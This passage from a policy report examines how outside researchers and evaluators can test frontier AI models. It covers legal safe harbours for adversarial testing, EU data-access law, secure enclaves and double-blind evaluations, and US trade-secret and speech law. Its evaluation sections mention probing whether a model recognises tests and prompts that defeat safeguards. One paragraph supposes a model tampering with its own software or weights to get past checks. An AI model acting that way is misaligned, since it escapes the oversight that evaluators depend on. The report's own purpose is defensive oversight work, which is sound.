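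The group may also lose access to the model before it finishes. On 8 May 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove two model versions from its interface on 10 August, according to its *Deprecations* page. Journal review can easily take longer than three months, so the researchers might be unable to run an extra test that a reviewer requested. Some model names don't refer to a fixed version. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the name "chat-latest" points to the model currently in ChatGPT, and the company replaced that model on 24 June. A group that ran a script using that name on 23 June and again on 25 June would have tested two different models.

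Cost is another obstacle. With 500 prompts in each of the 20 languages and 30 attempts at each prompt, the study needs 300,000 replies. If a reply averages 1,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $15, the replies would cost $4,500, not counting the English comparison or any long conversations. A department could pay this once, but probably not for four companies' models each time one of them changed. In October OpenAI began offering eligible subscribers up to $500 a month in free credits. At $500 a month, the study would take nine months, and the company might retire the model version being tested before it was finished.

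### A safe harbour for testing

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two promises. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company would agree not to sue anyone who tests its system in good faith and follows its published rules, and would waive any terms that prohibit the testing. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise these researchers' accounts, and would restore any that it closed by mistake. The self-harm group needs both, because a company that agreed not to sue could still close the group's accounts.

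Some companies already had a safe harbour in 2024, but it usually covered only conventional security research, such as finding ways to break into other people's accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the "sole discretion" to decide who had acted in good faith. That gives little protection to a researcher whose findings embarrass the company, so the proposal would let a court decide instead. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper, which suggests companies will make this promise if asked.

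A company's promise not to sue researchers doesn't protect them from criminal prosecution. This matters particularly for child safety, because a researcher may commit a crime just by asking an image generator for sexual images of children. Only governments can protect researchers who run such tests from prosecution. The US Department of Justice took a step toward this in 2022, when it announced that prosecutors should not bring charges over good-faith security research. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, a report by the US telecommunications agency, records that a number of respondents to its consultation asked for a safe harbour for research into AI risks.

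#### Reporting a flaw

In return for protection, researchers would follow rules borrowed from computer security. They would test only the systems the company had listed, report any flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

If the self-harm group reported dangerous replies in Welsh on 1 April 2027, it could publish the details on 30 June. A general weakness in small languages could take much longer to fix, so the group should be able to publish the pattern at once and hold back only the prompts that produce the worst replies. The same approach applies to an embedded evaluator's broad findings.

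The same prompts may work on other companies' chatbots. The group would then have to write to each company separately, and Longpre and colleagues found that disclosure procedures and the chance of a reply varied widely. The state offices in California and New York would not be much help either, since a chatbot that gives bad advice in Welsh is unlikely to count as a critical safety incident. Somebody needs to receive reports of ordinary flaws and pass them to every affected company.

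#### Attackers who call themselves researchers

Longpre and colleagues argue that the legal promise depends on what a person did, which a court can examine afterwards. This is their answer to developers who might object that criminals would claim the same protection. Somebody who used the model to run a fraud, or sold a flaw instead of reporting it, would have broken the rules and lost the protection. The existing terms also discourage honest people most, since a criminal has little reason to obey them.

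This works well for lawsuits but not for account suspensions. Leaving an account open gives a user more time to extract instructions for a pathogen, and a court that later punishes him can't take the instructions back. The paper therefore suggests that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, with traceable access keys and responsibility for any misuse. Meta has shared social media data through the University of Michigan in a similar way. The alternative is for developers to suspend accounts first and offer a prompt, independently reviewed appeal.

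The precautions should depend on the research subject. A group that studies hiring bias or self-harm advice doesn't ask for anything that would help a terrorist, so an appeals process is probably enough. For biology and hacking, advance approval seems worth the delay. Bucknall and Trager similarly propose giving each project only the access it needs, with an independent board making the decision. Limiting access in this way would also reduce the risk of someone using an interface to copy a model.

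### The companies' own programmes

OpenAI has long run a programme that gives researchers subsidised use of its models, but Bucknall and Trager's interviewees still found large experiments expensive. Longpre and colleagues complain that companies often don't tell applicants to their programmes they have been rejected, and report a strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI helps. They think a company may also favour researchers who share its values.

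Newer programmes select people by field. Commenters on the forum post mention OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, where outside organisations can apply for access to do cybersecurity work. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Rosalind, a biology model released in October 2026, to approved organisations for "internal research by authorized users". These terms suit a hospital or a drug company but not a freelance researcher, and they are meant to let scientists use the model for biology, not to let critics study the model itself.

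Under all these programmes, the company decides who may examine it. The EU has tried taking that decision away from companies, at least for some kinds of data.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is the EU's law on online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 sets out two routes by which these services must give data to researchers who study *systemic risks*. The term covers illegal content and harm to minors, health, fundamental rights, elections and public security.

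| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since 2023 | Fully since October 2025 |
| Who qualifies | Researchers without commercial interests who disclose their funding and can protect the data, including those at nonprofits | Researchers who also belong to a research organisation and will publish their results free of charge |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the country where the platform is established, usually Ireland |
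| What the platform can contest | Whether the researcher meets the conditions | The scope of the request, if the platform lacks the data or if access would seriously weaken security or expose trade secrets |

#### The case against X

The public route has produced the most conflict, mostly involving X, formerly Twitter. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that the Commission found X accepted only 4.7% of researchers' requests. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) adds that X was offering researchers no more than any customer could buy for $5,000 a month.

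In its reasons, the Commission says a platform has delayed unduly if it takes more than two months to process a researcher's request, as the German news site Netzpolitik explains in *Digital Services Act* (2026). Platforms also can't require researchers to pay for access or be based in the EU, or use their terms of service to ban all *scraping*, the automated copying of public pages.

Researchers can also go to court themselves. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International free access to public data, without quotas, until 30 June to study risks around the Hungarian election. The nonprofit had lost an earlier case over German elections because it waited too long to sue. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues say the new ruling lets researchers sue in their own country, which matters to small groups that can't afford lawyers in Dublin.

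On 15 July the Commission accepted X's promises to let eligible researchers scrape public posts, rebuild its vetting process and stop charging for access. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, doubts that these promises will last. He cites a tracker of researchers' correspondence with platforms, in which X had not directly granted any applications. Securing the promises took more than two years, a fine and a lawsuit, although they covered only posts that anyone could already read.

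#### The route to private data

Under the other, newer route, a researcher applies either to the regulator at home or to the one where the platform is established. The platform's regulator checks the application and, if it approves, sends the platform a reasoned request. The platform can ask for changes or go to mediation, and the regulator can later withdraw access if the researcher stops meeting the conditions. The law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, written some time after the Irish regulator issued guidance in February 2026, reported that the regulator had not yet used its power under this route. By September, though, the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was using the route to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026).

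### What would carry over to AI

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI must meet the resulting duties by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU. The company could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide revenue if it breaks the rules, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

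Much of Article 40's procedure would suit AI models well. A regulator can judge a child-safety project without worrying about the company's reputation, and a two-month deadline would be much better than no reply. The ruling on scraping also suggests that a law could override terms of service for researchers who meet set conditions. A law on adversarial testing would need stricter conditions, because a researcher who attacks a model may produce something harmful, whereas a scraper copies what is already public.

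The public-data route will probably reveal little about a chatbot, because people's conversations with it are private. The other route could reveal more, such as which news sites ChatGPT cites before an election. But the act doesn't define "data", and *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms use this gap to offer only aggregated, predefined datasets. OpenAI could also argue that token probabilities and fine-tuning are services it would have to build, not data. That argument seems fairly strong, so a law that names those functions would be better for researchers who need them.

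It also isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that ChatGPT doesn't search the web in many conversations. They think the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but nobody has settled this. If it doesn't count, researchers might not be able to ask what ChatGPT tells a suicidal teenager, though they could still ask how it ranks news about suicide.

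The user threshold excludes smaller companies. If the example developer had 10 million users in the EU, Article 40 wouldn't apply to it, however capable its model. The act's list of risks covers child safety, discrimination and the persuasion of voters but doesn't mention jobs, so an economist who wanted a chatbot's usage records to study wages would probably still have to ask the company.

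## Protecting weights, secrets and user data during access

Developers' most serious argument against deeper access is that every outsider they admit gives an attacker another way in. An intelligence service that can't break into a large developer might find it easier to break into a small nonprofit, or to bribe somebody who works there. The risk also grows with each organisation admitted. If each had a 1% chance of a serious breach in a year, a developer that worked with ten of them would have almost a 10% chance of at least one. An evaluator that works for several developers, as METR does, is an especially attractive target. If somebody copies the weights, the developer can't get them back, fix the copy or stop the thief from removing its safety training. The theft would then harm the public as well as the developer.

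The usual reply to the objection that outside access could cause leaks is that developers already trust their own employees, and six evaluators add little to the number of people who could leak something. That is true, but a company can watch and discipline its own staff more easily than outsiders. The strength of the objection depends on what an evaluator could take away.

### Four things that can leak

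The weights are the most valuable asset and the hardest to copy through an ordinary account. An outsider with black-box access can at most train an imitation on the model's answers, which is called *distillation*. Token probabilities and the raw chain of thought are better training material than the answers alone. Someone who can read the weights directly can copy them.

Knowing a developer's *training methods* could save a rival months of work. An evaluator learns a little about them from a model's internals and much more from documents, code and conversations with staff. A useful method may fit on one page, so it is much easier to take off-site than the weights.

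*Personal data*, if disclosed, can harm the people it describes and expose the company to lawsuits. Prompting a model alone rarely reveals much of it, though models sometimes repeat passages from their training data. Usage logs and incident records pose a greater risk. In the invented April break-in, for example, the logs an evaluator would want to read might contain Dutch patients' medication records.

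*Hazardous findings*, such as a prompt that defeats the safeguards or a good answer to a question about pathogens, differ from the other assets because the evaluator creates them. She can produce some with black-box access, and more dangerous ones with a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.

### The RUSI matrix

The most detailed account of these risks is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on three online workshops between October and December 2025 and on individual consultations, with 39 experts in all from AI companies, evaluators, governments and the cybersecurity field. Google supported the project. The study covers only closed models and leaves out access by government regulators.

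Its matrix rates how much each type of access would help with each type of attack or accident. A high rating means the attack would be much harder without that access. "Reconstruction" means learning enough about how a company built its model to make a similar one. A dash means the study gives no rating.

| Type of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the job |
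|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
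| Tools and environment | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and some are hard to defend. They give no rating for evaluators keeping read access to internals after the job ends, although a forgotten account would be an obvious way to steal weights. They call prompts and evaluation data the least risky types of access overall, but configuration has no high ratings.

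A bigger problem is that the matrix puts weights and activations in the same row. It rates reading internals as a high theft risk because anyone who can read the weights can copy them. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model recognises a test needs only the activations. If a developer can provide those without the weights, the high rating no longer applies.

The study's real cases also provide little evidence about evaluators. One involves a former Google employee charged with stealing trade secrets, and another involves hackers who stole login tokens for a chatbot. Only one case involves a company giving a model to outside researchers. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is a good reason not to send evaluators the weights, but it doesn't show that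 they would leak a model they used on the company's own machines.

Hurel and colleagues recommend technical, procedural and contractual controls for each risk. They make developers responsible for all the technical controls, which include login credentials that expire automatically and computing environments that block exports. Developers and evaluators share responsibility for most of the others, such as staff screening and a duty to report breaches. The recommendations have no entry for manipulation, the main danger of letting an outsider change a model's internals, though they include isolating any fine-tuning.

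The first recommendation in RUSI's summary of the study is that security concerns shouldn't impede safety-critical evaluation. The matrix can't establish this because it doesn't rate the benefits of access or the damage from a leak. But the recommendation is reasonable where a developer can reduce the risk enough to make the evaluation worthwhile.

### Watching the evaluator

The simplest safeguard is to keep the evaluator and her work on the company's premises. She works in a supervised room, on a company computer with no internet connection, and leaves her phone outside. Apollo Research has suggested such rooms for work on weights. OpenAI used a milder version in the summer of 2026, when the people reviewing its monitoring were accompanied and its devices stayed on site. These restrictions make copying much harder, but they also cut the evaluator off from her own software and from colleagues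 who might spot a mistake. Company laptops, such as those METR's staff use at Anthropic, are a compromise. The company can block copying and disable a lost machine, but it can't stop somebody from photographing the screen.

Logs and rate limits suit evaluators who work remotely. If a test needs 3,000 prompts, the company can cap the account at 5,000 and investigate if it reaches that limit. Anyone trying to distil the model would probably want far more prompts.

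But logs also show the company what the evaluator is testing. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outsiders can't fully trust an evaluator's independence or results if she lacks privacy from the developer. Even an honest developer can let test questions into its training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models it examined.

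Companies can also vet evaluating organisations before giving them access. Hurel and colleagues recommend screening the organisation's staff and checking its security. Screening might reveal an undisclosed job with a rival, but it wouldn't stop someone from hacking an honest employee's laptop, so the security check probably matters more.

### Sending the code to the model

With *remote execution*, the evaluator sends her program to the company, which runs it on the model and returns only the results. She can analyse the weights or activations without holding a copy of them.

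In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tested a procedure for evaluating a model with Anthropic and the British AI institute. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), each side could approve or refuse every computation, and the evaluation ran in under two hours. But the model was GPT-2, which anybody can download, and the test used five rows of a public biology dataset. The trial showed that the two sides could agree on a procedure when neither had real secrets to protect.

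On an ordinary computer, remote execution protects the company much better than the evaluator. Whoever runs the machine can read the evaluator's questions, and could also run a different model and send back false results.

### Confidential computing

Computers commonly encrypt data when storing it on disk or sending it over a network, but decrypt it in memory to work on it. Confidential computing keeps it encrypted in memory too, inside a protected environment called a *secure enclave*. Trask and colleagues explain how an enclave keeps data private and proves which program it is running.

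The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and it destroys that key when the enclave stops. A technician who inspected the memory from outside would see only scrambled data.

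To prove what is running, the chip computes a *hash* of each layer of software as it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the software. The chip signs the hashes in a report called an *attestation*. The evaluator, or somebody she trusts, can build the same software from its public source code and compare its hashes with those in the report. She sends her test questions only if the hashes match, and the developer makes the same check before sending the weights.

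Neither side then has to trust the other, but both must trust the chip's manufacturer, and the protection fails if the chip's secrets leak or the software has a serious flaw. Both sides also need to know that the approved program won't send their data out, which is difficult when the developer wants to hide some of the program's code. Trask and colleagues propose letting the developer hide passages of code while software checks that these passages use only operations from an agreed list, such as adding and multiplying, that can't send anything out.

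#### The Gemini pilot

The first test in which both sides had real secrets to protect used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The setup hid the evaluators' prompts from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators. Google announced the test in August 2026 in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, ran unpublished prompts from MLCommons, which produces the AILuminate safety benchmark. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own private prompts.

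Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge the gaps. Google's code included proprietary parts that the evaluators could neither inspect nor check against the list, and AVERI accepted this. Nobody outside Google can fully reproduce some of the system software, and a Google service signs and verifies the attestation. The evaluators therefore relied partly on Google not to access their prompts.

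The pilot was also an easy test for the developer, because the weights stayed in Google's own cloud. It shows that evaluators can keep their questions private if they place some trust in the developer. It is weaker evidence on whether a developer would put its best model on a machine somebody else controls. The evaluators only sent prompts and received outputs, so the pilot didn't test access to the model's internals.

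#### Reading internals in an enclave

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, proposes a design for deeper access that adds two parts to the enclave: a standard interface that lets an evaluator study internal signals without seeing the raw weights, and a controlled exit that limits what leaves. The paper proposes three setups that divide trust differently. According to the paper, the underlying confidential computing is ready for production, but developers still have to build and test the interface.

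Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tried part of such a system. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that Pour Demain used a tool to read activations from GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, running on eight chips in an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclave and has an interest in the result. Encryption made the model about 33% slower when the tool was reading activations, compared with about 7% in normal use. The tool slows the model more than encryption does. In timings that appear to come from another model, turning the tool on made each step three and a half times slower even without an enclave.

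The pilot shows that the method works on a large model, but not that it would stop a determined thief, because GLM-5.1's weights are already public. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, warned in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (October 2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but said it still provides a significant extra layer of defence. It seems right to use it as an extra layer, so a developer should keep the enclave in a well-guarded data centre and not relax its other controls because of the encryption.

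### Reading activations without taking the model

Suppose an evaluator needs 400 runs to check the example developer's claim about how its model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. Assume the model is the size of GLM-5.1 and each parameter takes up one byte, so the weights come to 744 gigabytes (GB). Assume also that it has 80 layers, each producing 8,000 two-byte numbers per token. If each run is 50,000 tokens long, the whole evaluation covers 20 million tokens.

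| What leaves the enclave | Amount of data | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer's activations for every token | 25,600 GB | 34 times as much |
| One layer's activations for every token | 320 GB | 43% |
| One layer's activations for 100 tokens in each run | 0.64 GB | 0.09% |
| 100 scores of four bytes for each run | 0.00016 GB | About 1 part in 4.7 million |

The researcher should send a program that reads the activations inside the enclave, estimates whether the model recognises the test and releases only the scores. Letting her take all the activations home would be a bad idea because they contain more data than the model itself. They also reveal something about the weights, because each layer uses its weights to turn the previous layer's output into its own.

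A controlled exit would enforce this by rejecting anything except 40,000 numbers in the agreed format. Even if she had secretly written the program to smuggle out the weights, she would need about 4.7 million evaluations to get them all. If the company let her take one layer's activations for 100 tokens per run, she would need only about 1,160, which is still impractical but by a much smaller margin.

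She also has to read what the model wrote to judge whether it misbehaved. At four bytes per token, the transcripts come to about 0.08 GB, far less than the weights. But they include the raw chain of thought, which would help a rival distill the model, so she should read them on a company machine and take away only her grades and a few approved excerpts.

The 33% slowdown from encryption is manageable. If the runs would otherwise take six days, they will take eight. Waiting for approval may add more time. If the company needs two days to review each new program, she can try at most ten in 20 business days, which leaves little room to follow up on unexpected results. The company could help by approving common tools in advance, so that she can combine them without a new review.

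### What the safeguards can't protect

These measures largely answer the objection that an evaluator might leave with the weights. They give much less protection to secrets that take up little space, such as the number of layers in a model, which fits in two digits. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive. The interface could hide some of this information by letting the evaluator ask for "the layer halfway through" instead of layer 40.

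An evaluator who sees an unusual training method in a document can remember it and describe it to a friend years later. Screening, confidentiality agreements and limits on working for rivals reduce this risk, and developers already accept much the same risk whenever an engineer resigns. The risk is a good reason to keep training documents from evaluators who don't need them, but a poor reason to refuse access to activations.

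A limit on the amount of data won't stop hazardous findings from leaking, since a prompt that defeats every safeguard may be only one paragraph long. Hurel and colleagues suggest that contracts require evaluators to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours. Evaluators also have to store such findings securely, which may be hard for a small organisation.

An enclave keeps a cloud company's staff from reading users' conversations, but an approved program can still return a result that identifies somebody. If an evaluator asks how many users in one village discussed a rare disease, and the answer is one, the neighbours may know who it is. The program could refuse to report small counts or add random errors to them. An evaluator who has to read whole conversations needs the names removed first, but the remaining details may still identify someone.

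The model itself may also be a threat, as the breaches of 2026 showed. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tampered with its own software or weights, the fingerprints would stop matching and the enclave would halt. That seems optimistic, because they say the chip takes each fingerprint when the software loads, so catching a later change would need continuous checks. Even with an enclave, a test of hacking skill still needs a working sandbox.

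The remaining objection is the burden on staff. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now hold back these evaluations more than computing costs do. Suppose four evaluators each submit ten programs a week and each program takes two hours to review. The reviews would take 80 hours a week, which is full-time work for two engineers who would otherwise be protecting the company from real attackers. A developer with $600 million in revenue can afford two more engineers, though it may struggle to find people who understand both security and machine learning. Shared tools would reduce the work, because one careful review could serve many evaluations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that companies have yet to adopt much of the possible infrastructure. Until they do, each new evaluator will add work for the same few people.

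## What a developer may lawfully withhold

A developer may have a legal reason to withhold a document even when it could safely show it to an outsider. Companies rely mainly on trade secrecy and on the First Amendment, which limits the American government's power to make people speak. They can also cite privacy, legal privilege, national security, competition law or a conflict with federal law. Most of these are much better reasons to keep information from the public than from a regulator that must keep it confidential.

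### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that a company has kept secret and that is valuable because competitors don't know it. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) explains that specific instructions, such as a recipe, qualify more easily than general descriptions because a rival can copy them directly. Suppose the example developer has found a way of filtering web pages that halves the cost of training. The method would probably qualify, but the fact that the company filters web pages wouldn't, since rivals already assume it.

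Unlike a patent, a trade secret loses its legal protection once it is published. If a developer posts its method online, competitors can use it, and a court can't make it secret again. If the developer instead sends the same description to an official who must keep it confidential, the method remains a trade secret unless the official leaks it or the government later decides to publish it.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government must pay if it takes them. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on its pesticides in order to sell them, and objected when the agency wanted to disclose some of the data and use them to assess rivals' products. The company's rights depended on when it had filed the data. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies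 marked as trade secrets, so disclosing those data could be a taking. After 1978 companies knew that the agency could disclose safety data, so Monsanto had no claim if it chose to file anyway.

An AI developer should check what confidentiality a regulator has promised before filing. SB 53, in the text AGORA reproduces, exempts incident reports, summaries of risk from a developer's internal use of its models, and employees' reports from California's public-records law. Officials may still share incident reports and employees' reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security.

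If a report filed with California reached a federal agency, it would come under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts confidential commercial information from disclosure. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the exemption covers at least commercial information that a company keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer has reason to mark its trade secrets before it files with California, because it can't control where the report goes next.

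Recent case law makes it hard to challenge a disclosure law before the state has published a trade secret. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to report information about their prices and costs. The state publishes much of this information, but can publish trade secrets only if the public interest requires it. A trade association, PhRMA, persuaded a district judge that this exception was an unconstitutional taking. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). According to the legal blog inversecondemnation, Oregon had never published a trade secret. A manufacturer would have a better case if the state were about to publish one of its secrets.

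In its petition to the Supreme Court, PhRMA (2026) objected that the ruling would bar drug manufacturers from ever bringing such a claim, on the theory that they can't expect secrecy. An AI company could argue that it had more reason than a drug manufacturer to expect secrecy, because its industry was barely regulated when it developed its methods.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment restricts laws that force companies to speak as well as laws that silence them. Courts apply a more lenient test to laws about commercial speech, which includes advertising and, in the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court that covers California), can also include other facts about a product. Whether a disclosure law survives a challenge depends largely on which test the court applies.

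| Test | Typical use | What the law needs to survive |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* (1985) | Factual, uncontroversial information about what a company sells | A reasonable link to a legitimate government interest, and no undue burden |
| *Central Hudson* (1980), or intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | Direct progress towards a substantial interest, without going further than necessary |
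| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech that isn't commercial | A compelling interest and a rule narrowly fitted to it |

Zauderer was an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to disclose those costs, reasoning that a business has little interest in keeping accurate facts from its customers. The same reasoning would easily justify requiring a developer to state which languages its model supports.

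A developer's opinion about the dangers of its model is harder to treat as a plain fact, and developers who object to giving one can cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) in their support. California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit held that these reports were probably not commercial speech, because the law made companies give their views on controversial subjects, and that the requirement would probably fail strict scrutiny. A developer could argue that people disagree just as strongly about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

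The Ninth Circuit's Oregon ruling a year later limits that argument. According to *What you don't know can hurt you*, an article in the legal newsletter Part of the Appeal, the ruling applies strict scrutiny to reporting requirements only when they demand a political or ideological statement. Judge Carlos Bea disagreed in part because he thought that making drug companies disclose their pricing strategy compelled non-commercial speech and failed strict scrutiny.

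### xAI's suit against California

xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 began to require public summaries of training data. xAI argued that the law was too vague, compelled it to speak and took its trade secrets without payment. Its motion, quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, said the law "hands competitors a roadmap" for developing models. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no exemption for trade secrets.

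xAI made its claim about trade secrets in two ways. It argued that the law is a *per se taking*, meaning that the state simply appropriates its property. Hattingh knows of nobody who has won such a claim over a trade secret. xAI also argued that the law is a *regulatory taking*, meaning that it interferes with the company's property too severely. To decide this, courts weigh the economic harm, the purpose of the law and whether the company could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret.

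The law's retroactive reach helps xAI's claim. California can normally argue that disclosure is a condition of selling in the state, and that a company that objects can stay away. That defence is weaker for models released since 2022, because a company can't go back and decide not to release them. Hattingh still doubts that the claim will succeed, because a high-level summary is unlikely to reveal a valuable method and companies in such a new industry couldn't reasonably assume that regulation would never come. He concedes that a confidential filing with a regulator might satisfy some of the public interest, but such a filing wouldn't tell an illustrator where a company got its pictures.

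#### The district court's ruling

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. In his order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. Someone who wants medical information, for example, might ask whether a model learned from medical data. Some people may avoid a model because they think its data are politically biased, but Bernal found nothing in the statute suggesting that California was trying to change what models say.

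He applied *Central Hudson* rather than the more lenient *Zauderer* standard. He said he might have been inclined to find that the law met *Zauderer*, but the Supreme Court has rarely used that standard outside misleading advertising. On vagueness, he noted that xAI objected to the law's lack of a definition of "dataset" but used the word without difficulty throughout its complaint. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

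The ruling is a limited victory for California. Bernal said xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning its First Amendment claim, though not a likelihood. To suspend the law, xAI had to show that it would probably win, but at trial California would have to justify the law. Evidence that consumers can't do much with the summaries would then hurt the state's case.

#### The appeal

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. California's brief called the required summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports a relaxed test for laws that promote accurate information about products. S.T.O.P. (2026), an anti-surveillance group, adds that xAI has already complied without apparent harm.

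That is good evidence that a vague summary does little damage, but it doesn't show what would happen if the state demanded more detail. xAI replied that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals which data to collect (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law lists twelve topics that a summary must include, but doesn't state that the list is exhaustive. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. The state should have an answer, because a company can't easily tell whether a short summary complies.

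Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position and cited the court's rulings on drug prices and climate disclosures. The court hadn't ruled by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force, and Bernal has paused his part of the case.

### What the speech cases mean for safety reports

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad First Amendment ruling for xAI could threaten SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law. Even if xAI lost, a ruling that applied intermediate scrutiny would give others firmer grounds to sue. The article relies mainly on Ben Rashkovich, whose organisation filed a brief against xAI, but his concern is reasonable, since a lawsuit can delay a law that courts eventually uphold.

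The Ninth Circuit's ruling on California's climate laws may be a bigger threat to safety frameworks. On 9 November, nine days before the xAI hearing, a divided panel let the state require large companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy. But it held that two other reporting requirements were probably unconstitutional. One covers emissions by suppliers and customers. The other would make companies with more than $500 million in revenue report every two years on climate-related financial risks (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026).

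The Ninth Circuit treated the emissions figures required by California's climate disclosure laws as factual commercial speech. It objected to the risk reports because they require "predictive, subjective, and potentially ideological judgments", in the words of the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). The ruling is preliminary, and a larger panel or the Supreme Court could reverse it.

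SB 53 requires both kinds of speech. The release date and supported languages in a model report are plain facts. A summary of a catastrophic-risk assessment looks more like the climate reports, because the company may have to predict whether its model could help someone kill more than 50 people.

California could reply that SB 53 leaves the conclusions to the company, which chooses its own thresholds and methods and then summarises assessments it has already made. Much of that summary can be factual, such as how many participants completed a task with the model's help. The state also has a stronger interest in preventing mass deaths than in informing investors, which would help if a court applied strict scrutiny. These are good arguments, but the climate ruling makes them less certain to succeed.

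Requirements to report incidents are probably safer from legal challenge, because the reports describe what a company's model has already done and go to officials in confidence. According to PhRMA's own petition, the Oregon ruling applied intermediate scrutiny to all "government reporting requirements" that compel "product-specific" information. Incident reports fit that description well, which weakens a possible objection that a confidential report isn't commercial speech because it can't help customers choose a product.

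### Other reasons for secrecy

#### Personal data

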